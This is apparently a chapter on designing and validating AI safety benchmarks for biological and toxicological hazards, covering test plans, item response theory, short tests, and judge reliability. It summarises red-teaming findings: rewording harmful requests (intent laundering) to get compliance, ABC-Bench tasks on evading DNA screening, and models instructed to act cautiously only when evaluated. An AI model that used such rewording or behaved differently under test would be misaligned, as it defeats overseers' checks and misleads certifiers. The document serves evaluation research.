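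*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) sorted 210 safety benchmarks by how well people already understood the risks they tested. Of these, 170 (81%) tested only known, predefined risks, and another 33 searched for new examples of risks that people already understood. Five tested problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but seldom treated as safety risks, and two covered risks that nobody had foreseen.

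For 166 of the benchmarks (79%), the main or only result was a pass or failure rate, in which a trivial lapse counts the same as a catastrophic one. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those came with a principled reason for the levels chosen.

Yu and colleagues found that 94% of the benchmarks acknowledged uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer. When designers tried to reduce it, they mostly checked whether judges or human annotators agreed with one another, and few designers repeated their runs or varied their prompts. Only 34% of the benchmarks were explicit about which risks they dealt with. A disclaimer that no test can guarantee safety gives a toxicology laboratory nothing to act on, because it applies to every benchmark, so a list of empty cells would be much more useful.

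These figures may not apply exactly to scientific benchmarks, because Yu and colleagues defined safety broadly and included tests of social bias and offensive language. Testing known risks is still useful, because most people who try to misuse a research agent will probably try something others have thought of before.

### Three ways of drawing the map

Designers of three recent biological benchmarks started from different places, and so they left out different things.

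Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) based the tasks in *ABC-Bench* on a pathway to harm. The tasks cover three steps that someone might take to acquire a hazardous DNA sequence: designing short fragments that fit together, getting them past the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders, and programming a robot to assemble them. Each task has up to ten variations. Experts with doctorates or equivalent experience spent 175 hours on the same tasks, and every model beat the median expert on every task it did not refuse.

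A pathway shows how the cells depend on one another. If an agent truly cannot do a necessary step, it cannot complete that route alone, but a human partner may be able to do the step, or there may be another route. Liu and colleagues say that their tasks do not cover every step of this pathway. ABC-Bench does not yet test buying materials or checking the finished product, which they also list as relevant abilities. They regard its reliance on coding as its most important limitation, since an agent that can find and interpret the biological information can do most of the remaining work by writing programs.

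A list of topics gives much broader coverage. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) divides biology into three tiers: a narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, a wider set of research with both good and bad uses, and related biology that a model should discuss freely. It splits each tier into themes and each theme into categories. Fifteen specialists wrote the prompts, and the team then checked the coverage and commissioned more to fill the gaps. The final version has 249 prompts in the catastrophe tier, 149 in the dual-use tier and 144 in the harmless tier.

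Dividing up the topics revealed a large weakness that the overall refusal rate would have hidden. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models, and the four best refused 94–97% of the prompts in the two hazardous tiers. But one theme accounted for 42–45% of those four models' failures, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it.

BioTIER maps topics but not stages of work. Each prompt is a single question to a model without tools, so the benchmark cannot show whether an agent would notice a hazard that emerges partway through a project. It does not cover jailbreaks or languages other than English. It also records only whether the model gave a substantive answer, so a vague and mistaken reply counts the same as an accurate protocol.

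For *DRYLAB-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) drew eight types of risk, such as drug resistance and immune evasion, from the Biological Weapons Convention, World Health Organization guidance, US executive orders and the EU's AI Act. They wrote 30 scenarios in which an agent proposes changes to a protein. Outsiders can check the categories against these public documents, so the designers cannot quietly drop an awkward one.

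Even so, the benchmark covers the categories very unevenly. Wang and colleagues kept a scenario only if they could score the agent's designs against published laboratory measurements. Two categories have six scenarios each, while agricultural and ecological risk has one. Because every scenario has equal weight, that category makes up about 3% of the overall score. The categories came from regulations, but their weights depended largely on the available data. The benchmark also covers only the design of single changes to a protein, not obtaining, producing or testing the result.

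Regulations tend to classify risks by subject and seldom by how a request is phrased, but phrasing can greatly affect whether a model refuses. Wang and colleagues rewrote their 30 tasks in two ways, once in neutral academic language and once with an explicit warning of the harm that success could do, without changing the underlying science. GPT-6 Astra refused 66.7% of the original requests, 50.0% of the academic versions and 90.0% of those with the warning. Claude Fable 5 was an exception and refused nearly everything in all three versions. For most models, a pass on an openly harmful request is poor evidence that they would pass on a concealed one, so the developer is right to give concealed harm its own column, even though it adds to the number of cells.

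Designers can combine these approaches. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) describes a framework by Ackerman and colleagues that divides biological threats into categories, tasks and queries, and accounts for the attacker's capability. A designer could take a test's domains from a list of topics and its stages from a pathway, then check the finished plan against regulations for omissions.

That last comparison can expose large gaps. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports an analysis that matched 194,955 benchmark questions to the capabilities listed under the EU AI Act. Of the coverage relevant to the regulation, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. No questions covered evading human oversight or self-replication.

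But regulators miss some risks too. Yu and colleagues examined AIR 2024, a general safety benchmark whose categories come from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. The most comprehensive of three earlier benchmarks covered only 71% of AIR 2024's detailed risk categories, so the official sources did add coverage. Yu and colleagues still found little in AIR 2024 about risks that might emerge outside those institutions' rules.

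### Stand-in tasks

Even with a complete map, designers cannot always write a realistic test item for every cell. For the most dangerous cells, the item or its answer key might teach readers how to cause harm. Designers therefore use stand-in tasks, which are safer tasks that should require the same knowledge or skill.

WMDP's questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, as a stand-in for it, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes the benchmark's 1,273 biology questions as a proxy for dual-use risk. ABC-Bench's fragment design and robot programming tasks are ordinary molecular biology, and Liu and colleagues omitted the screening task's prompt from their paper. Wang and colleagues avoided making anything dangerous by scoring designs against public data.

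Every stand-in requires inferring an agent's ability at the dangerous task from its performance on the safe one, and that inference can be wrong in either direction. An agent may score well on DRYLAB-Bench and still be far from producing a working pathogen, because the data only show what one change does to one protein in a laboratory assay. An agent that scores badly may be good at something the assays did not measure.

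Harmless stand-ins work better in capability tests than in behaviour tests. An agent that can assemble a harmless piece of DNA can probably assemble a harmful one, since much of the procedure is the same. But a well-behaved agent should help with the harmless piece, so helping with it is no evidence that an agent would help with the harmful one. Claude Opus 4.6 refused every attempt at ABC-Bench's screening task, more than half of the attempts at fragment design, and none at the robot task.

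A behaviour item therefore has to include a request that a safe agent would decline. The request is usually much less hazardous than the answer, since an item writer can ask for a lethal protocol without knowing one. If the agent complies, however, the evaluators have to judge and store a dangerous transcript. If the item involves equipment, no responsible laboratory will let the agent proceed, so the evaluators have to simulate the laboratory and hope that the agent does not recognise the simulation.

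Secrecy makes content validity harder to check. Marshall and colleagues understandably do not name the theme that most models failed, and they offer their data only to organisations with a record in AI safety research. A toxicology laboratory therefore cannot tell whether that theme overlaps with its own work. As a compromise, independent experts could inspect the items and publish how many fall in each cell.

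### Hazards that nobody has listed

A test plan includes only hazards that somebody has thought of. Haynes and Kubany, writing about clinical assessment in 1995, described content validity as conditional and dynamic, so a plan that is adequate for one purpose or at one time may be inadequate for another purpose or at a later time. Research agents add to the problem because they might discover a hazard while working.

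Yu and colleagues accept that nobody can list every risk, but argue that open-ended search can find more of them. Software can mutate existing prompts, language models can write new tests, human red teams can try to make the system fail, and researchers can let several agents interact. Earlier studies they cite used such methods to find failures nobody had anticipated, including larger models doing worse than smaller ones at certain tasks and herd behavior in groups of agents.

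A successful search proves that a failure exists but gives little information about how often it occurs. Suppose a red team makes 5,000 attempts on the developer's agent and gets 12 unsafe replies. The agent's failure rate can't be estimated as 0.24%, because the attempts were not a random sample of what toxicology staff will ask. The developer should add a cell for each new kind of failure, write new items for it and estimate the rate from those. Adding the 12 successful prompts to the benchmark instead would make the agent look worse than it is, since the team selected them because they worked.

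An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret, because the agent may be safe or the searchers may have lacked time, skill or imagination. An automated search also needs a judge to recognise failures, and a judge built around known hazards may miss a new one. The developer can at least report who searched, for how long, and whether they were still finding new kinds of failure when they stopped. Finding three new kinds in the final week would show that the map was incomplete. Finding none would be mildly reassuring, but only about the kinds of failure that the search methods used could find.

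Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use and adding a safety margin, as engineers do. This is sensible, but someone has to choose the margin, and no fixed factor corrects for a missing cell. Multiplying the developer's measured failure rate would also have no effect, because its agent had no failures in 240 items. The developer would have to apply the margin to an upper limit on the failure rate instead.

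## Writing and selecting test items

Once the developer has a test plan, it needs items for the cells. It can write them, commission them from specialists or take them from published benchmarks.

*Issues of Validity for Criterion-Referenced Measures* (Linn, 1980) describes Cronbach's check on whether the plan is precise enough to write from. Two teams independently build a version of the test from the same plan. If the developer's agent failed none of one team's items and nine of the other's, the plan would be leaving too much for the writers to decide.

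The developer will probably have more items than it can afford to run, since each may need a simulated laboratory and an expert to read the transcript. Educational testers choose items by looking at how earlier test-takers did on them. Two research groups applied this approach to AI safety benchmarks in 2026 and got impressive results for comparing models, but it can lead a developer to discard the wrong items when the goal is to certify a single agent.

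### Difficulty and discrimination

The simplest measure of an item's difficulty is the share of test-takers who fail it, but this depends heavily on who takes the test. For example, 30% of last year's models may fail an item that only 2% of this year's models fail. Item response theory tries to describe items and test-takers separately. According to *Comparison of CTT and IRT* (2025), a teaching module, psychometricians wanted ability estimates that do not depend on the choice of items, and item statistics that do not depend on the sample of people.

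Both of the 2026 studies use the two-parameter logistic model, a formula for the chance *P* that a test-taker passes an item:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability, which on a behaviour test means its tendency to respond safely. The difficulty *b* is the ability at which the chance of passing is 50%, and the discrimination *a* sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. For example, if an item has *b* = 0 and *a* = 2, two agents with abilities of −1 and 1 have 12% and 88% chances of passing, so the item separates them well. If *a* is 0.2 instead, the chances are 45% and 55%, and an assessor learns little about which agent is safer.

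The formula also gives an item's information, *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), which measures how much the item helps to estimate *θ*. For *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, an agent at *θ* = 0 has a 50% chance of passing, so the information is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. An agent at *θ* = 2 has a 98% chance, so the information is only about 0.07. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of *θ* is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. Ten such items give a standard error of 0.32 for the first agent and 1.2 for the second. Measuring the safer agent as precisely as the first would take about 14 times as many items.

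This is a problem for certification because an agent worth certifying passes nearly every item. The developer's agent passed all 240. For a perfect score, the formula has no finite best estimate of *θ*, since a higher value always fits slightly better. Researchers can get a finite estimate by adding a prior, an assumption about how ability is distributed, made before seeing the results. With a perfect score, though, the estimate depends a good deal on the prior.

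### Estimating item properties from a few hundred models

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), the larger of the two studies, collected answers from 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. Removing items with no valid answers and items on which every model got the same result left 5,067.

Human tests often have thousands of test-takers, so 192 is a small sample for this purpose. Suppose that, by luck, every model above a certain ability passes an item and every model below it fails. A steeper curve always fits such data better, so the estimate of *a* grows without limit. Anyone who then selects the items with the highest *a* will pick items whose estimates are high by chance.

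To see how serious this was, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeatedly split the models into two random halves and fitted the formula to each. They picked the 25 most discriminating items in the first half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the second. On AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests, only 28% and 38% remained. They then added priors that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values, which raised the figures to 68% and 76%. Even so, the selected items looked about a quarter to a third less discriminating on models that weren't used to select them. A developer with results from a dozen agents should probably not estimate discrimination at all.

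### What eight safety benchmarks have in common

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that could explain why scores rise and fall together. For the 134 models with complete data, one factor explained 47% of the variance, two 69% and three 77%.

The first factor was labeled refusal strictness. Models that did well on HarmBench also tended to do well on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests (a correlation of 0.89). Scores on both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, where models do well by answering harmless requests that look harmful. The second factor, truthfulness, was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. The third, contextual harm, linked AdvBench to a benchmark of health questions.

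The first factor counts against the developer's claim about toxicology, which fails if the agent passes because it is generally reluctant to help. On these benchmarks, the models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The benchmarks cover general misuse and very little laboratory science, so the pattern may be weaker in a scientific test. But the developer's 240 items are all hazardous, so its results cannot rule the pattern out.

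The third factor may be partly an artefact of the scoring method. Of the eight benchmarks, only AdvBench and the health benchmark score answers by searching for set phrases, which might make models' scores on the two rise and fall together. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat only the existence of at least two dimensions as robust, and they warn that their factor names are summaries, not validated constructs.

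Factors from capability tests need similar caution. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that estimates of underlying capability from a set of reasoning tasks mostly tracked model size.

### Very short tests

If most items add little information, a test can leave them out. A fixed short test gives every model the same few informative items. An adaptive test picks the item most informative at the model's current estimated ability, updates the estimate after the model answers, and picks again.

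Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated the items on three quarters of the models and tried the short tests on the rest. Three fixed 25-item tests recovered the three factors with less error than random sets of the same size, although the difference for contextual harm was tiny (0.065 against 0.067). About ten adaptive items estimated full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% less error than ten random items, at 1–3% of the cost of the full benchmarks.

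Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, asked whether a short test ranks models in the same order as the full benchmark. On the general safety benchmark AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively selected items out of 5,694 gave a rank correlation of 0.91. On WMDP's biology questions, it took 78 items out of 1,273 to reach 0.90.

| | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Spagliardi and colleagues |
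|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 8 | 6 |
| Models | 192 | 29 to 82 per benchmark |
| Main measure of success | Error in estimating the full score | Agreement with the full ranking |
| Reported saving | 97–99% on several benchmarks | 80–99.9% where the ranking target was within reach |
| Where random items did as well | Five of eight benchmarks, by 50 items | HarmBench, and longer tests on SafetyBench |

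Random selection compares better with adaptive selection than the headline savings suggest. On SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice safety questions, random selection reached the ranking target with about 556 items, while the adaptive method had not reached it after 3,000. The advantage of careful selection also tends to shrink as tests get longer, because a larger random sample includes many of the informative items anyway.

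### Ranking models and certifying one agent

An item that every model passes cannot help to rank them, so both groups removed such items first. Spagliardi and colleagues dropped any item whose variance across models was 0.01 or less, which, with at most 82 models, removes only items on which all the models agreed. The selection methods then favour items on which existing models differ most.

Someone writing a certificate wants to know how often the agent will fail. Testers call a test norm-referenced if it compares test-takers with one another, and criterion-referenced if it compares each of them with a fixed standard, such as the developer's pass mark of 239 out of 240. Linn explains that a random sample from a fully defined set of items lets testers estimate, as a range, what percentage of the whole set the person would pass under identical conditions. A sample chosen because it separates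 earlier models well is not random, so it doesn't support that estimate.

The error can be large. Suppose a bank holds 1,000 hazardous requests. Existing models all pass 900 of them and differ on the other 100, so the short test takes all its items from the 100. A new agent, trained differently, passes all 100 but fails 45 of the 900. Its failure rate on the full bank is 4.5%, more than twice the developer's limit of 1 in 50, but the short test shows no failures.

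This could easily happen with research agents. Nearly all the calibration data come from models without a harness, and on SciHazard the deep research agents refused less often than ordinary models. A harness might bring back failures that developers had trained out of the bare model.

Researchers can try to correct for selection by predicting a model's score on the full benchmark from its score on the shortened one, but they have to learn the relationship between the two from earlier models. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks. All of them relied on the new model resembling the old ones. When the new models were stronger than those used for calibration, the predictions became markedly less accurate, and few methods beat simply averaging a model's scores on a random sample of items.

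Researchers have long disputed whether criterion-referenced tests need items on which scores vary. Woodson's *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests* rejects the view that they don't, because that view judges items by statistics from a sample. The same objection applies to AI benchmarks. An item is not worth including if no possible agent would fail it, but a badly trained agent might still fail an item that 192 particular models passed. Those models' results cannot show which kind of item it is.

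A test that ranks models well can also estimate their failure rates very poorly, because the ranking would stay the same if every model's failure rate doubled. If an agent passes all ten items on a test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still 26%, even if the items were a random sample, because an agent that fails on 26% of requests has about a 5% chance of passing ten in a row. The fixed test of refusal strictness had a typical error of 0.047 on a score from 0 to 1. That error is small enough to tell a cautious model from a reckless one, but it is more than twice the 0.02 that the developer is trying to establish.

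An agent can pass the ten hard items and still fail easier ones, like the agent that fails 45 of the "easy" 900. An advocate of adaptive testing could argue that an agent that passes the hard items would pass the easy ones too, because in the formula a higher *θ* raises the chance of passing every item. Whether the formula holds for a new agent has to be tested.

### Where short tests are useful

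A better defence of short tests is that they have uses other than certification. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend them for checking models throughout development, for instance after fine-tuning or a change to the system prompt. They also say that a reduced test doesn't show that the full benchmark predicts safety in use, or that the same items will stay informative for future models.

Screening works well because a short test can be enough to reject an agent, even though it isn't enough to certify one. If a new version of the developer's agent supplies a workable nerve-agent protocol on a 30-item screening test, the developer can stop and save the cost of the full test. If the agent passes all 30 items, the developer runs the full test as planned. Spagliardi and colleagues add that the savings can pay for broader coverage. For this developer, toxicology items would be a very good use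 of the money.

Quotas can reduce how much information a short test loses. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues spread 25 items over all eight benchmarks instead of using a separate truthfulness test, the rank correlation for TruthfulQA fell from 0.73 to 0.60. Spagliardi and colleagues tried a quota for each quarter of the difficulty range. This raised agreement from 0.68 to 0.84 with 68 items on SafetyBench, but lowered it from 0.88 to 0.84 with six items on AIR-Bench.

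Quotas based on difficulty do not guarantee coverage of content, so the developer should take its quotas from the test plan. One item from each of the plan's 30 filled cells would make a reasonable screening test. The developer should choose some of these items at random, from a pool that includes items every earlier agent passed.

### Inconsistent answers

Two agents can have the same pass rate but very different patterns of passes. Suppose an agent at *θ* = 0 takes an easy item (*b* = −1) and a hard one (*b* = 1), both with *a* = 2. It has an 88% chance of passing the easy item and a 12% chance of passing the hard one. It therefore has a 78% chance of passing only the easy item and a 1.4% chance of passing only the hard one. Both patterns give a pass rate of 50%, but passing only the hard item should make an assessor suspicious.

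Person-fit statistics extend this comparison to a whole test. They measure how improbable a full set of answers is, given the test-taker's estimated ability. In human testing, a very improbable pattern can indicate cheating or carelessness.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the idea on models that they had told to behave with maximum caution because someone was evaluating them. With the threshold set to flag 10% of genuine models, the statistic caught 90% of the instructed models when the instruction applied only to their weakest category of harm, and 97% when it applied only if a trigger phrase appeared. When the instruction applied to every item, the statistic caught only 35%, because a model that is cautious throughout looks like an ordinary, safer model. Comparing results on a new 40-item test with the model's earlier record caught 84% of these uniformly cautious models.

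These results are encouraging, but they come from only about 30 runs of each kind. The models were following a prompt, so the experiments do not show that the method would catch a model trained to evade it.

False alarms also matter. If 1 in 20 agents submitted for certification were selectively cautious, and a test caught 90% of them but also flagged 10% of the honest agents, about two thirds of the flagged agents would be honest. A flag is therefore a poor reason to reject an agent without investigating further.

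Person fit is no help with the developer's own result, because an agent that passes all 240 items has no surprising failures. To find out whether the agent was just more careful during the test, the developer would need an earlier record of its behaviour or, better, evidence from real use.

A related check compares a model's answer to each item with its answer on an earlier date. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested one model through a commercial service and found that its scores on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items had changed after two months, compared with the 2.0% expected from ordinary variation. A certificate for version 2.0 of an agent would be worth little if the model behind it had changed that much under the same name.

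### Answer options that give the answer away

Statistics from earlier models can also reveal faulty items. A common fault in multiple-choice tests is that a test-taker can find the right answer without knowing the subject. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP's biology questions, and that options such as "All of the above" are usually right. The small model gemma-2b-it answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 orders of the options. It still got 39 of these right in every order when the researchers removed the question.

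*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a fuller check in which three larger models, given only the answer options for all 1,273 questions, chose correctly 50–55% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing. All three were right on 405 questions (32%), compared with about 20 expected if they had guessed independently.

The researchers set the 405 aside and kept the other 868 as a more robust test. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.4% on the full set and 64.6% on the robust one. On questions that the researchers could ask without showing answer options, it scored 46.3%.

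On WMDP these shortcuts cause false alarms, but in a multiple-choice test of safe laboratory practice they could hide a weakness. If item writers make the cautious option the longest and most detailed, an agent can pass by picking the longest answer, even if it doesn't know which practice is safe.

*BenchMarker* (2026) points out that a capable model shown only the answer options may work out the missing question, which takes real knowledge. Deleting every question that a model can answer from the options alone would therefore remove too many. The paper's method instead asks a model to reconstruct the question and flags the item only if the model answers correctly and its reconstruction doesn't match the original.

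The results in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that this distinction matters for WMDP. The paper compares a model trained on ordinary data with one trained on data strictly filtered to remove hazardous biology. Filtering lowered the score from 73.3% to 49.1% on the 405 suspect questions and from 43.2% to 34.7% on the robust ones. If the suspect questions needed no biology, filtering should have made little difference to the score on them. Many of them probably test a mixture of knowledge and clever guessing, so a developer would do better to rewrite the answer options than to discard the questions.

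### Leaked items

A model may also have seen the test during training. Kearns lists this among the main reasons benchmark scores can misstate a model's capabilities.

Dates help separate leakage from other faults. One of the three models in *Deep Ignorance* had a reported knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before WMDP became public in March 2024. That model did the best of the three when given only the answer options, so leakage is unlikely to explain its success.

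For a new agent, the developer can write fresh items to the same plan and compare the results, but a small fresh set may not reveal a leak. If the agent's true failure rate is 4%, it has a 9% chance of passing all 60 items in a fresh set. Keeping most of the items private from the start is more reliable than detecting a leak afterwards. The developer should also keep track of who has run the items, because running one on a model through an outside company's service shows it to that company.

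### Wording that gives away the purpose

Behaviour items have no answer options, but their wording can also give the answer away. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that many requests in AdvBench and HarmBench contain overtly malicious language, which people with real malicious intent seldom use. When the researchers removed this language but kept the intent, models that had refused nearly all of the requests complied with most of them. Such wording may also let a model recognise that it is being tested.

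The repeated phrases also produce near-copies. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 items were almost identical to another item. At a looser similarity threshold, only about 11% of its items were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems.

Near-copies cause particular trouble for item selection. The two-parameter formula assumes that, among models of equal ability, passing one item does not change the probability of passing another. If five items are versions of one request, a model will tend to pass or fail all five together. These matching results look like strong agreement about which models are safe, which raises the items' estimated discrimination, and an automatic method may then choose several of them for the same short test. The developer should remove near-copies before fitting the formula.

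Item writers can avoid much of this by starting from real work. A toxicologist could supply an ordinary laboratory request, and a second specialist could change its purpose or one technical detail so that a careful agent should decline it. The original request then becomes the harmless version for comparison, much like the harmless questions in SciHazard.

### Items that behave differently for some models

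All of these faults have something in common: an item favours some models for reasons unrelated to their overall ability. The two-parameter formula has no room for this, because it places every model on a single line. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, use a method that does. LSIRM stands for latent space item response model, and it puts models and items on a shared two-dimensional map. The chance of passing depends on three quantities:

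log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *θ* + *β* − *d*

Here *θ* is the model's overall performance, *β* is how easy the item is overall, and *d* is the distance between the model and the item on the map. If *θ* + *β* = 4, the model has a 3% chance of failing an item at a distance of 0.5 and a 27% chance of failing an item with the same *β* at a distance of 3. The fitting procedure places models near the items on which they do unexpectedly well, and an evaluator then looks at what neighbouring items have in common.

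Luo and colleagues fitted the map to 1,348 models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Within several tasks, items clustered by their correct answer. In a logic task called Web of Lies, one model was right on all 122 items whose answer was "Yes" and wrong on all 128 whose answer was "No". Another model did the opposite. Their accuracies, 49% and 51%, did not reveal these patterns.

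The same problem could arise in a safety test that has equal numbers of hazardous and harmless requests. An agent that refuses everything and one that answers everything would both score 50%. On the map, the two types of request would form separate clusters, with each agent close to the type it handles well.

The choice of what to count can greatly change a comparison between models. Two models in the study differed by only 14 correct answers in total but disagreed on 2,158 items. Luo and colleagues estimated how much each model's score rose or fell depending on which answer was correct, and removed that effect. One model fell from 396th to 814th, and the other rose from 344th to 97th.

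The adjusted ranking is not necessarily the true one. In a separate experiment with 17 models, a similar adjustment moved the ranking further from the one obtained by scoring the full text of the answers (the correlation fell from 0.98 to 0.88). The map can show that some items behave differently, but someone still has to read them to find out why.

Items in a scientific safety benchmark might cluster by wording, stage of research or domain. If they cluster by wording, the writers should revise them. If pharmacology items fall far from virology items for many models, the difference may be real. Deleting the unusual items would then hide what a toxicology laboratory needs to know, so the developer should keep them and report the domains separately. Finding these clusters requires results from many agents, and the developer cannot tell where toxicology items fall until somebody has written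 them and tested agents on them.

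## Scoring responses and estimating reliability

The developer's agent passed all 240 items, but a judge had to decide that each transcript was safe. Another judge might have disagreed, and the agent might have answered differently on another run.

### Agreement between scorers

The simplest check is to give two judges the same transcripts and count how often they agree. On a safety test this figure is usually high, because most transcripts are plainly safe. Suppose each judge marks 12 of the 240 transcripts as unsafe, but only three transcripts are marked by both. The judges agree on 222 transcripts, or 92.5%, even though they disagree about 18 of the 21 that at least one of them marked as unsafe.

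Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The judges disagreed on 18 of 240 responses, or 7.5%. They gave 24 "unsafe" ratings out of 480, and pairing those ratings at random would produce a disagreement 9.5% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement, which here is only 0.21. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Klaus Krippendorff suggested requiring at least 0.8, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. On a scale with several levels, alpha can also count a three-level gap as worse than a one-level gap.

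If both judges mark all 240 transcripts as safe, the expected disagreement is zero and alpha is undefined. These ratings are no evidence that the judges can recognise an unsafe reply. To test this, the developer has to mix in transcripts from a worse-behaved agent.

### How SciHazard scores harm

Judges may also disagree because they define "harmful" differently. Li, Xiong and colleagues examined this problem when they designed the scoring for SciHazard.

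The benchmark's hazardous questions for seven disciplines that deal with physical materials start from 1,548 controlled substances, taken from sources such as the Chemical Weapons Convention and US drug schedules. Language models identified three technical obstacles to misusing each substance, then wrote questions about overcoming them at four stages, from acquisition to delivery. The questions for the other five disciplines, which include law and economics, start from destructive scenarios drawn from material such as cyberattack reports and studies of financial crises.

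Each question has a severity from 1 to 5, based on how strictly regulators control the material and how openly the user seeks to cause harm. Three language models voted on the severity. On 360 questions that experts also rated, the vote matched the experts' rating 91% of the time and never differed from it by more than one level.

The harm score for a reply is

harm = severity × *R* × (*E* + *N*) / 8

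*R* is 0 if the agent refuses and 1 if it doesn't. *E* is executability, a rating from 1 to 4 of how close the reply comes to a complete, workable procedure. *N* is added risk, a rating from 1 to 4 of how far the reply goes beyond what the user could easily find elsewhere. A reply with *E* = 3 and *N* = 2 to a severity-4 question scores 4 × 5/8 = 2.5. Oddly, a useless reply to a severity-5 question scores 1.25, which is higher than the score of 1 for the most detailed and novel reply to a severity-1 question.

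Li, Xiong and colleagues tested the ratings on 173 queries, each paired with a model's reply. Three doctoral candidates in the relevant field rated every reply independently. They checked the facts, wrote out the plan that the reply would support and looked for gaps in it. They then rated executability and added risk, and finally gave an overall harm rating from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.811 for executability and 0.768 for added risk, but only 0.568 for the overall rating.

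When experts disagree on an overall rating, the likely reason is that they weigh a reply's level of detail and the severity of the danger differently. One expert may be more alarmed by a detailed recipe for something mildly dangerous, and another by a vague account of a terrible weapon, even if they agree about what both replies contain.

Clearer definitions may explain part of the gain. The executability scale describes what is missing at each level, while the overall scale labels its levels with terms such as "moderate harm" and "high harm". When Li, Xiong and colleagues combined each expert's two ratings using the formula, alpha rose to 0.832, but that figure slightly overstates the experts' agreement because the formula multiplies all three experts' ratings by the same severity.

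The developer's claim is about usable help with poisoning people, which is close to what executability measures. The developer could decide before the test that any reply that scores 3 or 4 on executability counts as unsafe. If two judges disagreed, they would then be arguing about whether a procedure has critical gaps, which is much easier to settle than whether it is harmful.

### Checking a model judge against experts

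Most benchmarks use a language model as the judge because expert scoring is slow. In the SciHazard study, each reply took an average of 1.47 hours to rate, plus 0.62 hours for each of two rounds of review. If 1.47 hours is one expert's time, three experts would need more than 1,000 hours combined to rate the developer's 240 transcripts.

SciHazard uses a model to judge how executable a reply is and how much risk it adds. For executability, the model first searches for evidence and writes a ten-point checklist from the question alone, marking the steps the procedure cannot work without. It then compares the reply with the checklist. For added risk, it extracts up to ten technical claims from the reply and searches the web to see how easily a user could find each one.

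Li, Xiong and colleagues compared the judge's harm scores with the experts' using weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, kappa was 0.774, while the best of four earlier scoring methods reached 0.407 with the same model. That comparison favours the new method because the experts' scores came from the same formula that the new judge uses. A better comparison is with the agreement between pairs of experts, which averaged 0.848, slightly higher than the judge's agreement with the experts.

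Agreement on ordinary replies doesn't show what a judge is responding to. Li, Xiong and colleagues also altered 200 harmful replies. When they changed critical values, such as temperatures, so that the procedures would fail, the harm score fell by 27%. When they added safety warnings without changing the harmful content, it fell by only 4%, but the score from StrongReject, one of the older methods, fell by 54%. A judge whose scores drop that much because of added warnings would be a poor choice for the developer.

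Crude scoring rules can be even worse. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared a model judge with a program that detected refusals from set phrases. Across 11,622 responses, their agreement was poor (a kappa of 0.35), and using the program would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Another scoring program mistook the pronoun "I" for a multiple-choice answer, which inflated the gap between two agent frameworks from 15 to 48 percentage points. Gringras found the error by reading the raw outputs, which every assessor should do for at least a sample.

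For a certificate, the most important property of a judge is how often it marks an unsafe reply as safe. Overall agreement can be high even when the judge often makes this error. If 2% of replies are unsafe, a judge that misses half of them but makes no other errors is still right 99% of the time.

Missed failures also make the developer's test easier to pass. If the judge misses a quarter of unsafe replies, an agent that fails on 2% of requests appears to fail on 1.5%, and its chance of passing rises from 4.6% to 12%. The developer can estimate the miss rate by giving the judge replies that experts have found unsafe. If the judge catches all 60 in a random sample, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 5% for replies of that kind.

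### Safe on average and safe every time

A language model usually chooses its words with some randomness, so the same request can produce a refusal in one run and a protocol in another. An average failure rate, such as xAI's limit of 1 in 20, does not show whether the agent always fails on a few items or occasionally fails on many. Running each item only once cannot distinguish these two cases.

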